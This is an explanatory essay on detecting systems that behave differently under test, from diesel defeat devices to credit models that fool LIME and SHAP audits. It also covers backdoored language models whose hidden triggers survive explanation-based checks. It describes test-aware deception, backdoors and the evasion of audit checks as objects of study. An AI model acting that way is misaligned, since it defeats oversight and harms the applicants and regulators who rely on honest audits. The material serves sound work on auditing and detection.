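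One low score proves little, since every model switches from refusal to approval somewhere. The program therefore compares the scores of all the queries with those of real cases the auditor has held back. A large gap between the two sets of scores means the model's outputs for queries differ from its outputs for the real cases around them.

Carmichael and Scheirer used the same three data sets. For each explanation method, they examined five deceptive models and three undisguised ones, which relied on the sensitive feature for every input.

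| Method | Gap for undisguised models | Gap for deceptive models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |

With the right threshold, the program detected every deceptive model and raised no false alarms. For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 worked. For LIME, the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, a range no wider than the 0.01 to 0.02 by which the gaps typically varied between repeated runs. The researchers also found this range by comparing deceptive and undisguised models, which an auditor with one unknown model cannot do.

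A second program tries to correct the explanation by throwing out queries with suspicious scores and drawing new ones until it has enough. On the COMPAS data, one deception had cut the agreement between LIME's ranking and the features the model really used from 0.31 to 0.10, and the correction restored it to 0.31. The correction worked less well for one of the models trained on the communities data, where it raised the sensitive feature only to second place in LIME's explanations. Carmichael and Scheirer found SHAP easier to defend than LIME, because its queries are more realistic. With Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja's generator, LIME had done better on two of the three datasets, so which explanation method is safer depends on the defence the auditor uses.

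This approach requires only the ability to query the model and a separate sample of real cases, so the auditor needs no training data. Collecting the sample can be expensive, but the program was almost as accurate when it learned from only 10% of the COMPAS data. Results became stable after about 1,000 queries.

Secrecy matters more, because the comparison works only if the company treats the auditor's real cases like its other real cases. The audit therefore has to be unannounced. A company that knew the date could apply the presentable rule to every case until the auditor had finished, and the gap would disappear. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a company that cheats only occasionally, but they point to earlier work in which infrequent manipulation proved difficult to detect.

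### When the company computes the explanation itself

Both repairs assume that somebody outside the company controls the queries, and this is the first limit of the comparison with Volkswagen. Volkswagen needed software that recognised the test because regulators could run its cars on their own rollers, as California's did. A bank that explains its own decisions doesn't need to recognise a test, because it could compute the explanation from a different model or write down plausible reasons without computing anything. A better generator doesn't help if the bank runs it, nor does a comparison with real cases if the bank supplies the cases and the decisions.

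A language model under examination may even write the explanation itself. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied language models that sort texts into categories and give a short reason for each choice. An attacker had trained the models to choose the attacker's category whenever a hidden trigger appeared, such as a meaningless pair of letters, so a review calling a film "god awful" could be labelled positive. These models did not distinguish audits from ordinary use, and the attacker need not be the company that runs them. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about a cheating bank, but it tests whether an explanation can expose the model that wrote it.

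In the basic check, the auditor asks the model for a category and a one-sentence summary, then measures how much of the summary's wording comes from the text. A triggered model often picks the attacker's category and writes a summary that has little to do with the text. The auditor sets the threshold with 256 ordinary examples and doesn't need to know the trigger. Liu and Zou tried the check on 40 combinations of model, data set and type of trigger. Without the check, the triggers worked at least 98.7% of the time. With it, fewer than 2% of the attacks got through in 37 of the combinations, and the check rejected at most 3.7% of harmless texts. In the worst combination, which involved news articles, half of the attacks got through.

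Liu and Zou then tested an attacker who adapts, by training one of the models to produce the attacker's category together with a summary that fits the text. They ran this test only on news articles, their hardest data set. Even when the threshold allowed 10% of harmless articles to be rejected, the basic check let through 69% to 92% of the attacks, depending on the trigger.

In a more thorough check, the auditor asks the model to quote its evidence word for word, then has the same model classify the quotations alone, the article without them, and separate parts of the article, to see whether the answers are consistent. This takes up to 12 queries per article, and 46% to 63% of the attacks still got through. Many attacks succeeded with exact quotations, so invalid quotations do not account for the failures. An exact quotation can still contain the trigger, and the auditor is relying on the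 corrupted model to judge its own evidence.

Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates". Their checks gave a strong signal of whether an explanation draws on the text, but only a partial signal of whether the quoted passages support the category. They consider it an open problem to determine whether those passages caused the decision. A lender makes that kind of causal claim when it gives notice of the "principal reasons" for a refusal.

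## A mathematical test for systems that behave differently outside the test

The defences described so far each counter a known kind of cheating. CurveDiff searches for stored test cycles, and the repaired versions of LIME and SHAP target models that recognise explanation queries. A group of computer scientists wanted a general definition that would cover any system that behaves one way under test and another in use. They call such systems "doped". Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space*, trace the term "software doping" to media coverage of the diesel scandal around 2015.

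*Facets of Software Doping* (Barthe, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2016) defines software as doped if its manufacturer has hidden a function in it that is designed to favour some party against the interest of the user or society. Printers that refuse another company's compatible ink are a common example. Some smartphones ran faster when they detected a program that measures speed, which is closer to what Volkswagen did.

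Intent is hard to establish from outside. An Apple software update disabled iPhones that unauthorised shops had repaired. This looked deliberate but turned out to be an error, which Apple fixed. The phones would have behaved the same way if Apple had meant to punish their owners. The formal definitions therefore cover only behaviour, so a system can fail the test without anybody having cheated.

### From identical outputs to similar outputs

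The formal theory begins with *Is your software on dope?* (D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues, 2017). Under its first definition, a program is clean if it gives the same output for the same standard input under all the conditions of interest. A clean printer, for example, prints an ordinary document identically with every compatible cartridge. The definition doesn't cover non-standard inputs, so the printer is still clean if the manufacturer adds a new file format that works only with its own cartridges.

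This freedom makes the definition useless for diesel cars. If the standard input is the official test cycle, a Volkswagen with a defeat device counts as clean, because the definition doesn't cover what the car does on the road.

D'Argenio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model of an engine. Its only input is the throttle position t, from 0 to 2, and the official test covers positions up to 1. The engine emits t³ / (2 × dose) of NOx, where the dose is the amount of urea that the software injects. A clean program always injects t², so emissions are t / 2 and never exceed 1. A doped program also injects t² up to position 1, so the two behave identically in the test. Above position 1 it injects only t, so emissions are t² / 2 and reach 2 at full throttle.

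To tell them apart, the definition has to cover inputs near the standard ones. This requires a contract with five parts.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a test of a diesel car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StdIn | The standard inputs | The official test cycle |
| d_In | The distance between two inputs | The difference in speed at the same second |
| d_Out | The distance between two outputs | The difference in NOx per kilometre |
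| κ_i | The greatest distance from a standard input at which the contract still applies | For example, 15 km/h |
| κ_o | The greatest difference the contract allows between outputs | For example, 180 mg/km |

Write P(i) for the output that the system P produces for the input i. The system is robustly clean if, for every standard input i and every other input i′,

d_In(i, i′) ≤ κ_i implies d_Out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ κ_o

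The test requires that inputs close to a standard input give outputs close to the standard output. With κ_i = 2 and κ_o = 1, the honest engine passes because no two of its emission values differ by more than 1. The doped engine fails because it emits 0.5 at position 1 and 2 at position 2.

The contract applies for as long as the car's speed has stayed within κ_i of the test cycle's at every second so far. After a larger departure, it sets no limit on the rest of the drive. Volkswagen's stored profiles worked in a similar way, but an examiner can choose a wider band than Volkswagen did. *Verification, Testing, and Runtime Monitoring of Automotive Exhaust Emissions* (Hermanns, Biewer and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2013 VW Sharan that would leave its test mode within three minutes if driven 5 km/h slower than the European test cycle. With κ_i set to 15 km/h, the contract would still cover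 that drive.

Real machines rarely produce exactly the same output twice, so the full definition compares sets of possible outputs. Every output possible on one drive must be within κ_o of some output possible on the other.

A fixed pair of thresholds is crude, because it allows the same difference in output for a tiny change of input as for a large one. The more general rule, which Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) call func-cleanness, replaces both thresholds with a function f:

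d_Out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_In(i, i′))

The two outputs may differ by at most f(d), where d is the distance between the two inputs. Robust cleanness is the case where f(d) equals κ_o for distances up to κ_i and is infinite beyond that.

### A van on the rollers

Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested a diesel Nissan NV200 Evalia for robust cleanness, using the thresholds in the table above. A driver took the van through the New European Driving Cycle, the EU's official test cycle when the scandal broke, and then through two variants. In one, the van accelerated at 1.5 instead of 0.94 metres per second squared at four points. In the other, its speed rose and fell continuously by up to 5 km/h around the official speed. The driver's errors added to these differences, but both drives stayed within 15 km/h of the first.

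| Cycle | CO₂ (g/km) | NOx (mg/km) | NOx difference | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official | 189 | 180 | – | – |
| Harder acceleration | 186 | 204 | 24 | Pass |
| Wave | 182 | 584 | 404 | Fail |

The wave more than tripled the NOx, while CO₂, which rises with the fuel burned, fell slightly. The extra NOx is therefore unlikely to come from the engine working harder. But constant small changes of speed might also disrupt a legitimate emissions control that reacts slowly, so the result does not prove the van had a defeat device. The van's result on the official cycle also did not match its data sheet, which the researchers attributed to a lack of calibration and of the optimisations a manufacturer would make.

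Nissan had never agreed to this contract, but Biewer and colleagues argue that breaking a contract with very generous tolerances is still convincing evidence. The van showed more than twice the difference the contract allowed.

Human drivers cause a further difficulty because they may accelerate late. At 0.94 metres per second squared, a car gains about 17 km/h in five seconds, so a driver who starts five seconds late can end up more than 15 km/h away from the cycle. The contract then no longer applies, and even a huge rise in NOx goes unnoticed. Ignoring small delays can also produce false alarms. In their 2020 paper, Biewer and colleagues therefore let each moment of one drive match a slightly earlier or later moment of the other. In their diesel tests, this method flagged a case of doping that robust cleanness had missed.

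### Two Audis and a search for the worst cycle

The researchers had to devise the van's two test variants themselves. In 2023, Biewer and colleagues automated the search for a revealing test cycle and applied it to two diesel Audi A6 cars, one registered in June 2020 and its successor from 2021.

Trying thousands of cycles on a real car would be slow and expensive, so the researchers built a predictor. They drove each car on ordinary roads and recorded its speed, acceleration and NOx emissions every second through its diagnostic port. The predictor estimates the NOx for each second of a new cycle by averaging the NOx readings from all recorded seconds with a speed within 2 km/h and an acceleration within 2 m/s² of that second's values.

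The search program starts with a cycle that stays within 15 km/h of the official one, alters it at random and predicts the emissions. It keeps alterations that reduce the margin

κ_o − |NOx on the official cycle − NOx on the altered cycle|

and occasionally keeps one that increases it, so that the search does not get stuck. A negative margin means that the car has broken the contract. The program stops when it finds one, or after 3,000 rounds.

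The researchers set κ_o to the gap between the EU's laboratory and road limits for NOx. The laboratory limit is 80 mg/km. The road limit they used was 168 mg/km for the older car and 120 mg/km for the newer one, which gives tolerances of 88 mg/km and 40 mg/km.

| | 2020 car | 2021 car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted NOx on the official cycle (mg/km) | 86 | 9 |
| Tolerance κ_o | 88 | 40 |
| Predicted NOx on the worst cycle found | 182 | 11 |
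| Margin | 88 − 96 = −8 | 40 − 2 = 38 |

The older car fails, and the newer one passes easily, even after 100 separate searches. (One line of the paper gives the older car's first figure as 84, apparently a misprint, since only 86 produces the reported margin of −8.)

These are unconfirmed predictions, since Biewer and colleagues left driving the two cycles with a real car to future work. An error of 5% in the predicted 182 mg/km would be enough to turn the older car's failure into a pass. The predictor would also barely distinguish the Nissan's normal and harder acceleration, because its tolerance for acceleration is more than three times the difference between them.

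A more basic problem is that the predictor learns only from road driving. It estimates that the car would emit 86 mg/km on the official cycle if the car behaved as it does on the road. A car that detected the cycle would emit less in a real laboratory, which the predictor could not show.

The contract also compares a car's emissions across cycles rather than against the legal limit. The 2021 car would fail if it emitted 50 mg/km on a nearby cycle, even though that is below the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km. A car that emitted 500 mg/km on every cycle would pass because its emissions are consistent.

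### From cars to applicants

Biewer and colleagues then apply the rule to decisions about people, where it tests individual fairness, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. They build on a definition by Dwork and colleagues, which limits the difference between two people's scores to a constant L times the distance between the people.

A toy hiring system shows why the researchers replace the constant L with a function f. The system combines five marks, each between 0 and 1, into an overall score. In one version, lowering an applicant's skill mark from 0.20 to 0.19 lowers the overall score by 0.03 points, which the researchers consider acceptable. The two inputs are 0.0045 apart on their distance measure, so L must be at least 6.7 to allow the drop. In a second version, lowering the mark from 0.20 to 0.13 lowers the score by 0.18 points, which they consider unfair.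 These inputs are 0.0313 apart, and 6.7 × 0.0313 = 0.21, so the same constant allows this drop too. The function f allows a change in score of roughly 8 times the distance when the inputs are very close, but only 4 times when they are moderately far apart. It permits the first drop but not the second, for which its limit is 0.126 points.

Their main example is an invented university that scores applicants for a doctoral programme. The scoring system uses the ranking of the applicant's last university, their average grade and a test result. An employee rejects everyone below a certain score unless she finds a fault in the scoring, and a monitor helps her to look for faults. For each real applicant, the monitor generates similar, synthetic applicants, obtains their scores from the system and searches for the lowest value of

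f(d_In(real, synthetic)) − d_Out(P(real), P(synthetic))

Real applicants thus replace the official test cycle. If the monitor compared them only with one another, it would detect unfair treatment only when a suitable counterpart happened to apply.

In the story, 4,096 people apply and the monitor flags three.

- **Alexa** has a low score. Her synthetic counterpart scores far higher, although the only difference is that he attended the university one place below hers in the ranking. The employee discovers that Alexa's university is attended mainly by people of colour, which suggests racial discrimination.
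- **John** has an average score, and his counterpart scores much lower. His test result was only 13%, so the system had favoured him, and the employee rejects him.
- **Eugene** has a top score, and his counterpart has an average one. The employee suspects that his score is too high, but he would have gone through to the next stage anyway.

The monitor identifies pairs of scores that are inconsistent with each other, and a person has to work out which score is wrong and why. A negative value proves that the system broke the rule for that applicant, but a positive value means only that the search found no violation in the time available. Biewer and colleagues call the scenario a toy example and do not claim that the monitor is ready for real use.

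### Applying the rule to explanation queries

The same rule could help expose a model that treats explanation queries differently from real cases. The researchers did not try this, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose f allows the score to differ by 5 points for every €1,000 difference in income. The refused applicant from the loan example earns €28,000 and scores 70. An examiner sends a query about a person who earns €29,000 and is otherwise identical. The model recognises the query, applies its presentable rule and returns 40. The function allows a gap of 5 points, but the actual gap is 30, so the margin is 5 − 30 = −25. The negative margin shows a violation, which the examiner can find without knowing how the model recognises queries.

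Now suppose the person in the query earns €48,000. At a distance of €20,000, f allows a gap of 100 points, the entire scale, so no answer can break the rule. Even at €6,000, f allows a 30-point gap.

Explanation methods often send queries that are far from real cases. In the SHAP calculation for this applicant, the queries changed the income from €28,000 to €40,000, a distance at which f allows 60 points. The examiner would therefore also have to send queries close to real applicants. Because these are the most realistic queries, a deceptive model may misclassify them as real cases and apply the rule it actually uses. The examiner would then see no violation, but the answers would be truthful, and it may be possible to compute a truthful explanation from them.

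A careful company could avoid a sudden gap by phasing in the presentable rule as the income in the query moves away from the applicant's. Biewer and colleagues raised a similar concern about cars in 2019, warning that manufacturers could get around the ban on defeat devices with software that changes its behaviour gradually but ends up with drastically different emissions.

### Who sets the distances

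A generous contract lets almost any system pass, so it matters who writes it. In the 2019 paper, Biewer and colleagues suggest that carmakers could publish their tolerances so that buyers can compare models, or the authorities could set them by law. If a bank chose its own tolerances, it could adjust them in its own favour, along with the explanation method and the comparison customer.

Distances between people are much harder to define than distances between drives. Speed and NOx have natural units, though the Nissan contract measured only speed, so two drives at the same speeds counted as identical whatever the outside temperature. For people, somebody has to decide how many euros of income are equivalent to one year of age. If a year counts as a large distance, the rule permits large differences in score between young and old applicants. If age does not count at all, two people who differ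 only in age are at distance zero, and with f(0) = 0 they must receive the same score. Choosing the distance therefore settles much of what counts as discrimination. Biewer and colleagues offer no default values for decisions about people and regard the choice as an open problem for several disciplines.

### Far from the standard inputs

Barthe and colleagues had good reason to limit the rule to a reasonable distance, since other requirements may apply beyond it. For instance, a battery may need to refuse a charger whose current is far above the standard.

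But a cheating manufacturer can use the same freedom. The New European Driving Cycle lasts 1,180 seconds, while Fiat's timer allowed the cleaner settings for up to 1,600 seconds. Every variant of that cycle would end before the timer ran out, so no contract based on it could expose the timer. Road tests can cover longer and more varied journeys, though they also have limits.

For a credit model, the examiner could compare neighbouring queries with each other instead of comparing each one with a real applicant. Going from €28,000 to €48,000 takes twenty steps of €1,000, and a sudden 30-point change between any two neighbours would break the 5-point limit. Dwork and colleagues' definition covers all pairs of inputs, real or not. Biewer and colleagues dropped this requirement partly because unfairness towards hypothetical people has little practical importance. That reasoning suits a fairness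 monitor, but a model that deceives explanation methods does so in its answers about hypothetical people.

### How many tests are enough

Driving three thousand rounds of the search on a real car would take 41 days without a break. Biewer and colleagues therefore propose recording a car in ordinary use, learning a predictor from the recordings, and running the search on the predictor. The examiner then drives only the worst cycle on the real car. If the car does not behave as predicted, the new measurements improve the predictor and the search starts again.

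Credit models are much quicker to query, but searching 3,000 synthetic applicants for each of 4,096 real ones would still take more than 12 million queries. That many would be difficult for an examiner who follows Carmichael and Scheirer's advice to send queries slowly to avoid detection.

Passing tests, however many, cannot prove that a system is clean. Cleanness is a relation between different runs of a program, unlike many software requirements, which concern one run at a time. Its full definition also covers every output the system could have produced, but Biewer and colleagues point out that a tester observes only one run at a time.

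Someone with access to the program itself could in principle prove that it is robustly clean. Hermanns and colleagues report that an automatic checker verified a toy program as robustly clean and rejected a doped version. They add that carmakers rarely make their engine software available, so outsiders usually have to rely on tests, which can reveal a violation but cannot rule one out.

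## Road testing after 2015 and what it can teach AI audits

The European Union started moving emissions tests onto the road before the Volkswagen scandal broke. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, were studying road tests by 2007, according to its briefing *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023). The first package of road-test rules passed a vote in May 2015, four months before the EPA accused Volkswagen, but it only required manufacturers to measure and report emissions. A second package, which passed in October 2015, set a limit on them.

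The United States had already fixed this problem for trucks. In 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled a case over software that let their engines pass the laboratory test but changed the fuel injection timing during steady motorway driving, which saved fuel and raised NOx emissions. The settlements introduced limits that applied across a wide range of engine speeds and loads instead of one fixed cycle, and they required checks on trucks in traffic. West Virginia University built portable equipment for those checks, long before its engineers measured the Volkswagens' emissions. But these rules covered only heavy engines. Passenger cars still had to pass only laboratory tests, and in 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing software to recognise those tests.

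### A new cycle and a drive in traffic

Since 1 September 2017, a new car model has had to pass two new tests before its manufacturer can sell it in the EU. One is a laboratory test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicle Test Procedure (WLTP), which replaced the New European Driving Cycle. The UK's Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit, which checks cars against both new tests, says the WLTP drive lasts 30 minutes and covers just over 23 km, with a top speed of 131 km/h.

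The new cycle is more realistic than the old one, but it is still fixed and published, so software could recognise it in the same way. Its main purpose is to give buyers better figures for fuel consumption and CO₂. The second test, Real Driving Emissions (RDE), is the one that protects against cheating. A driver takes the car onto public roads while a portable instrument measures the exhaust. The British unit's drives last 1.5 to 2 hours and include urban, rural and motorway stretches in normal traffic.

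No two road tests are the same, so a manufacturer has no fixed speed profile to store. They are also far too long to be covered by a timer like Fiat's, which ran out after 1,600 seconds.

### Which trips count

A driver could try to make a car fail a road test by racing it up a mountain, or pass by crawling along an empty road, so the rules exclude some trips. DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the road-test rules, groups the checks into three steps.

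1. The trip must meet general conditions on matters such as the route, temperature, altitude and fuel. For example, European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1154* (2017) says that the urban part should use roads with a speed limit of 60 km/h or less.
2. The driving must be neither too aggressive nor too gentle, and the route must not climb too much.
3. A program divides the recording into overlapping windows and compares the CO₂ per kilometre in each with the car's WLTP result. Enough windows must fall within a set margin. A large difference suggests unusual driving.

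Some unusual trips still count, but the rules adjust the result. If the car emits far more CO₂ than in the laboratory (the threshold is 20% to 30%), a formula scales its NOx down. In the British tests, a temperature below 3 °C counts as an "extended" condition, and the testers divide the emissions by 1.6. A car that emits 120 mg/km on such a day gets a result of 75 mg/km, under the diesel limit of 80.

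These rules protect honest manufacturers from unfair tests, but every manufacturer can also learn the test's limits from them. The legal definition of real driving emissions has also become more closely tied to the test. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) defined them as the emissions of a vehicle "under its normal conditions of use". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, defines them as emissions under the test conditions listed in its annex.

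### How far a car may exceed the limit

A car may emit more on the road than in the laboratory. The rules multiply the laboratory limit by a conformity factor:

road limit = conformity factor × laboratory limit

The laboratory NOx limit for a diesel car is 80 mg/km and the factor was initially 2.1, so the road limit was 80 × 2.1 = 168 mg/km. The car has to meet the road limit over the whole trip and over the urban part alone.

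| Stage | Start | Factor | Road limit for diesel NOx (mg/km) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euro 6d-TEMP | September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Euro 6d | January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 |
| Euro 6e | September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 |

The original plan for 2020 was a factor of 1.5, which gives the 120 mg/km that Biewer and colleagues used for their newer Audi. Regulators lowered the factor to 1.43 before it took effect. This would shrink the tolerance in that test from 40 to 34 mg/km, and the car would still pass easily.

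The Joint Research Centre explains the first factor as an allowance for statistical uncertainty in the procedure and the portable instruments. But the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016), which introduced the factor, set the requirements in two steps so that manufacturers could adapt gradually. Only the second step was the limit plus a margin for measurement error, which was 0.5 at the time. So more than half of the extra 1.1 in the first factor was a concession to the industry.

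In December 2018, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no authority to introduce the factors on its own. A higher court set the ruling aside in 2022 because the cities that had sued had no right to bring the case. The European Parliament wanted to abolish the factors by the end of September 2022, but the member states' governments objected that portable instruments were still inaccurate. Meanwhile, the Joint Research Centre kept reassessing the instruments and suggested that the margin could fall to 0.32 in 2020 and 0.23 in 2021. The margin is now 0.10, and the law treats it purely as measurement error.

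Euro 7 applies to new types of car from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later. It barely tightens the exhaust limits (Origo, *Komoly felügyeletet kapnak az új autók, véget érhet az emissziós trükközés*, 2026, a Hungarian news report). The diesel limit for NOx stays at 80 mg/km, and the UN road-test procedure that Euro 7 adopts has the same margin of 0.10.

The larger change is in how long a car must meet emissions limits. Checks on cars in use previously covered five years or 100,000 km. Under Euro 7, the limits apply for eight years or 160,000 km, whichever comes first. The NOx limit then rises by 20%, to 96 mg/km, until the car reaches ten years or 200,000 km.

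Euro 7 also requires a monitor in the car that records NOx during ordinary driving. It must detect emissions of 200 mg/km for a diesel, which is 2.5 times the limit, and it must warn the driver and send anonymous data to the authorities. These monitors could supply road data from far more cars than any laboratory can test. Origo expects them to catch owners who remove their soot filters or block the exhaust gas recirculation. The readings are weaker evidence against the manufacturer, which builds and programs the monitor, unless somebody checks them with an independent instrument.

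### Checking cars that people already own

Approval tests can only show how the car that the manufacturer submitted behaves. A 2018 EU law therefore requires national authorities and the Commission to take cars from the market, test them in the laboratory and on the road, and look for defeat devices. Recognised third parties, such as independent laboratories, may run such tests too, and Euro 7 obliges manufacturers to give them the necessary data. (Who pays a laboratory also affects how far to trust it, which is a problem that auditors know well.)

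An outside tester who measures high emissions still has to find out whether they are legitimate. Manufacturers may relax emissions control in some situations, for instance to protect the engine. The legal term for such a setting is an auxiliary emission strategy. The European Union (2018) let national authorities decide who could see a manufacturer's detailed description of these strategies.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) gave outsiders more help by requiring manufacturers to supply a document that lets an independent tester judge whether high emissions come from a declared strategy or possibly from a defeat device. Third parties can request this document. Newer cars must also signal through the diagnostic port when an auxiliary strategy is running. The manufacturer programs that signal, so it could be false, but a false signal would be easier to disprove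 than a vague excuse, because a sudden rise in measured NOx would contradict a report that the car is running its normal strategy.

Authorities can't test every model this way, so they have to choose which ones to test, and remote sensing can help. A roadside device shines a beam of light across the lane and measures the pollutants in a passing car's exhaust by the light they absorb, while a camera reads the number plate to identify the model. One reading covers only an instant of driving and proves little about that car, but thousands of readings can show that a model is much dirtier than its competitors.

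### Changing one condition at a time

A high reading on the road does not show what caused it. The ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) sets out a seven-step method for narrowing down the cause without access to the car's software. The tester uses remote sensing and other data to pick a suspicious car, then confirms with cheap sensors that it passes the official test but emits more on the road. Next, the tester fits full instruments and changes one condition at a time on the road, looking for sudden jumps in emissions. Laboratory tests help identify what triggers each jump. After analysing the results, a government agency can confront the manufacturer and repeat the tests in light of its answers.

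The researchers tried the method on two diesel Mercedes cars, a C200 and a C180. This table shows some of the results for both cars from the ICCT's summary of the study, *A step-by-step methodology for vehicle testing to catch defeat devices*.

| Car | Test | Temperature | NOx as a multiple of the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C200 | Official laboratory cycle, cold engine | 23 °C | 0.85 |
| C200 | Official laboratory cycle, warm engine | 23 °C | 2.6 |
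| C180 | Urban laboratory cycle | 23 °C | 9.9 |
| C180 | Urban laboratory cycle | 12 °C | 16 |
| C180 | Urban laboratory cycle | 0 °C | 20 |

The first pair of results is the most suspicious. The C200 drove the same cycle at the same temperature both times, but its NOx tripled when it started with a warm engine. A cold engine should pollute more, yet the car was cleaner when it started cold, as it did in the official test.

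The C180's results are harder to interpret, because an engine may legitimately need different settings in cold air. The ICCT suspected that both the exhaust gas recirculation and the urea system became less effective at around 12 °C, a common spring temperature in much of Europe. It also found signs that urea treatment weakened depending on the time elapsed, distance driven or urea used since the engine started. It thought these strategies were probably illegal under US guidance. Mercedes denied wrongdoing in 2018, when the German regulator reported five illegal defeat devices in a van with a similar engine.

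Testing one condition at a time takes few runs, but it can miss a trigger that requires two conditions together. For ten conditions that are each either on or off, it takes 11 runs, including the starting point, while testing every combination takes 1,024. It helps to start with a drive on which the car's emissions are already high. If removing one condition makes the car clean again, that condition is part of the trigger, even if it does nothing by itself.

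Britain's Vehicle Market Surveillance Unit has used similar variations in routine checks. Its 2023 programme included tests at 0 °C, a road test with a warm engine, and two road-type tests back to back in a cold laboratory. The back-to-back tests could expose a timer set to outlast a single Real Driving Emissions (RDE) trip.

### Cleaner cars, within the test conditions

The Joint Research Centre has measured emissions from 117 petrol and diesel cars on the road since 2015. About a quarter were models approved before road tests became compulsory, and the Centre tested them on the same kind of drive as the newer cars. Most of the older diesels emitted far more NOx than their laboratory limits of 180 or 80 mg/km, and some emitted several grams per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 newer cars met the road limits. Petrol cars had also improved, but less than diesels.

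The improvement among Euro 6 diesels is good evidence that the reform worked. A stricter laboratory limit can't explain it, because their limit was 80 mg/km both before and after the road test began. The Joint Research Centre credits the road test with forcing manufacturers to improve their exhaust treatment and keep it running, and DieselNet largely agrees.

The comparison has limits. The older group contained only about 29 cars, including petrol models. The Joint Research Centre helped to develop the road test, so it was partly assessing its own work. To pass, cars had to stay below 168 or 114 mg/km rather than 80.

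The newer cars' passing results also came only from valid trips. RDE covers a large share of ordinary driving, but *On road vehicle emissions beyond RDE conditions* (2019) notes that its boundaries exclude some altitudes, temperatures and driving styles. A car that emitted much more NOx outside those boundaries could pass every valid road test. Manufacturers no longer gain much by recognising a speed profile, but their software could still use temperature or altitude readings to infer that a test is unlikely. Market surveillance can include tests outside the boundaries, although the Joint Research Centre had tested only about 120 cars in use by 2023.

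The reform did not clean up cars that were already on the road. The campaign group Transport & Environment estimated that there were 51 million "dirty" diesels in the EU in 2019, though that figure is old and depends on the group's own definition. The effects of a bad test can last a long time, since a car approved in 2016 may still be in use in the 2030s.

### Taking the audit to the customers' channel

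Biewer and colleagues blame the diesel scandal on reliance on a single, precisely defined test, which made it trivial for software engineers to detect. A bank could similarly detect an audit if it faced only one standard audit through one dedicated interface. The equivalent of a road test would examine the decisions the bank's customers actually receive.

Suppose the bank from the loan example has recorded its decisions on 1,000 real applicants. During an audit, an examiner resubmits the same records. If the bank hasn't updated the model and the model has no random element, every decision should match the original. If 60 applicants whom the bank refused are now approved, the model is behaving differently under audit.

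Replaying real records would catch a bank that switches to an acceptable-looking model during an audit. It would miss the kind of model that Slack and colleagues built, which detects explanation queries by their odd combinations of values. Given real records, such a model would repeat its original decisions, including the discriminatory ones, so the audit would find no mismatch.

To catch that model, the examiner can compare the explanations with the live decisions. Suppose the explanations give age no weight. The examiner pairs each applicant under 30 with one over 40 who has nearly the same income and debt. In 300 of 400 pairs, the bank made the same decision for both people. In the other 100, it refused only the younger person 90 times and only the older person 10 times. If age made no difference, the younger person should be the one refused in about 50 of those 100 pairs, with a standard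 deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The actual count of 90 is eight standard deviations higher.

In the invented model, which uses only income, age and debt, such a gap would contradict the explanations. Real models may use hundreds of features, and younger applicants may differ in features the examiner did not match, such as length of credit history. The gap would then justify further tests, as a high road reading does for a car.

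Examiners can also submit invented applicants through the web form customers use, without announcing it. They can then copy the ICCT's method by keeping the applicant fixed and changing one circumstance of the test at a time.

| What changes | How the examiner tests it | What a different answer would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Channel | Submit the case through the audit interface and through the web form | The bank treats the audit interface differently |
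| Date | Submit it before and during an announced audit | The bank changes the model for the audit |
| Surrounding queries | Submit it alone and among thousands of near-copies | The model looks for the pattern of an explanation method |

Suppose the refused applicant scores 70 through both the web form and the audit interface, but 40 when her case arrives among 5,000 altered copies. The batch of copies then triggers the lower score. The web form may show only a refusal or an approval, but the switch would still be visible because the bank refuses anyone who scores above 50.

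In this respect, a credit model is easier to test than a car. Cold air can affect an engine for legitimate reasons, but the choice of web form should never affect an applicant's risk score. A difference in any of these tests is therefore hard to excuse unless the bank updated the model in between.

The effect of realism is harder to isolate because the examiner has to change the applicant to make the query look odd. If a 24-year-old with a pensioner's credit history gets a different score, that may be a sign of deception or just the model's normal response to unusual data. Biewer and colleagues' distance rules are more useful here.

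### What the examiner gives up

Testing in ordinary use gives the examiner somewhat less control and makes results harder to compare. The EU needed rules about valid trips, a correction for CO₂ and a conformity factor before it could hold different cars to one limit on the road. Live credit decisions pose similar problems. Two banks attract different applicants, a bank may update its model during a study, and some kinds of applicant may be too rare for a reliable comparison.

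Legal access is also harder to get for loan tests than for road tests. Anyone can hire a car, fit an instrument to it and drive it on a public road. An examiner who applies for loans under invented identities may break the law on false statements to lenders, and the bank's identity checks may block the applications anyway. Using real volunteers would avoid false identities, but an examiner can't vary a volunteer's age or income, and repeated applications could harm the volunteer's credit record. A supervisor would probably need explicit legal authority to send test cases, and the bank would have to keep them out of its accounts without learning in advance which ones they were.

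Using recorded decisions avoids the need to invent applicants, but the records contain people's incomes, debts and sometimes health or family circumstances, so an outside researcher would need a lawful reason to see them. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, because a few exact figures can identify a person. Blurring the figures makes it harder to match similar applicants. Records may also lack the feature that matters most, because a lender that never asks about ethnicity cannot supply it for a discrimination study. Collecting decisions directly from customers avoids relying on the lender's choice of records, but the people who volunteer may not be typical.

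Inspecting the software can't easily replace road testing. Biewer and colleagues point out that intellectual property law usually protects commercial software against reverse engineering. Testers can at least drive a car without its maker watching, but a bank's model may never leave the bank's computers.

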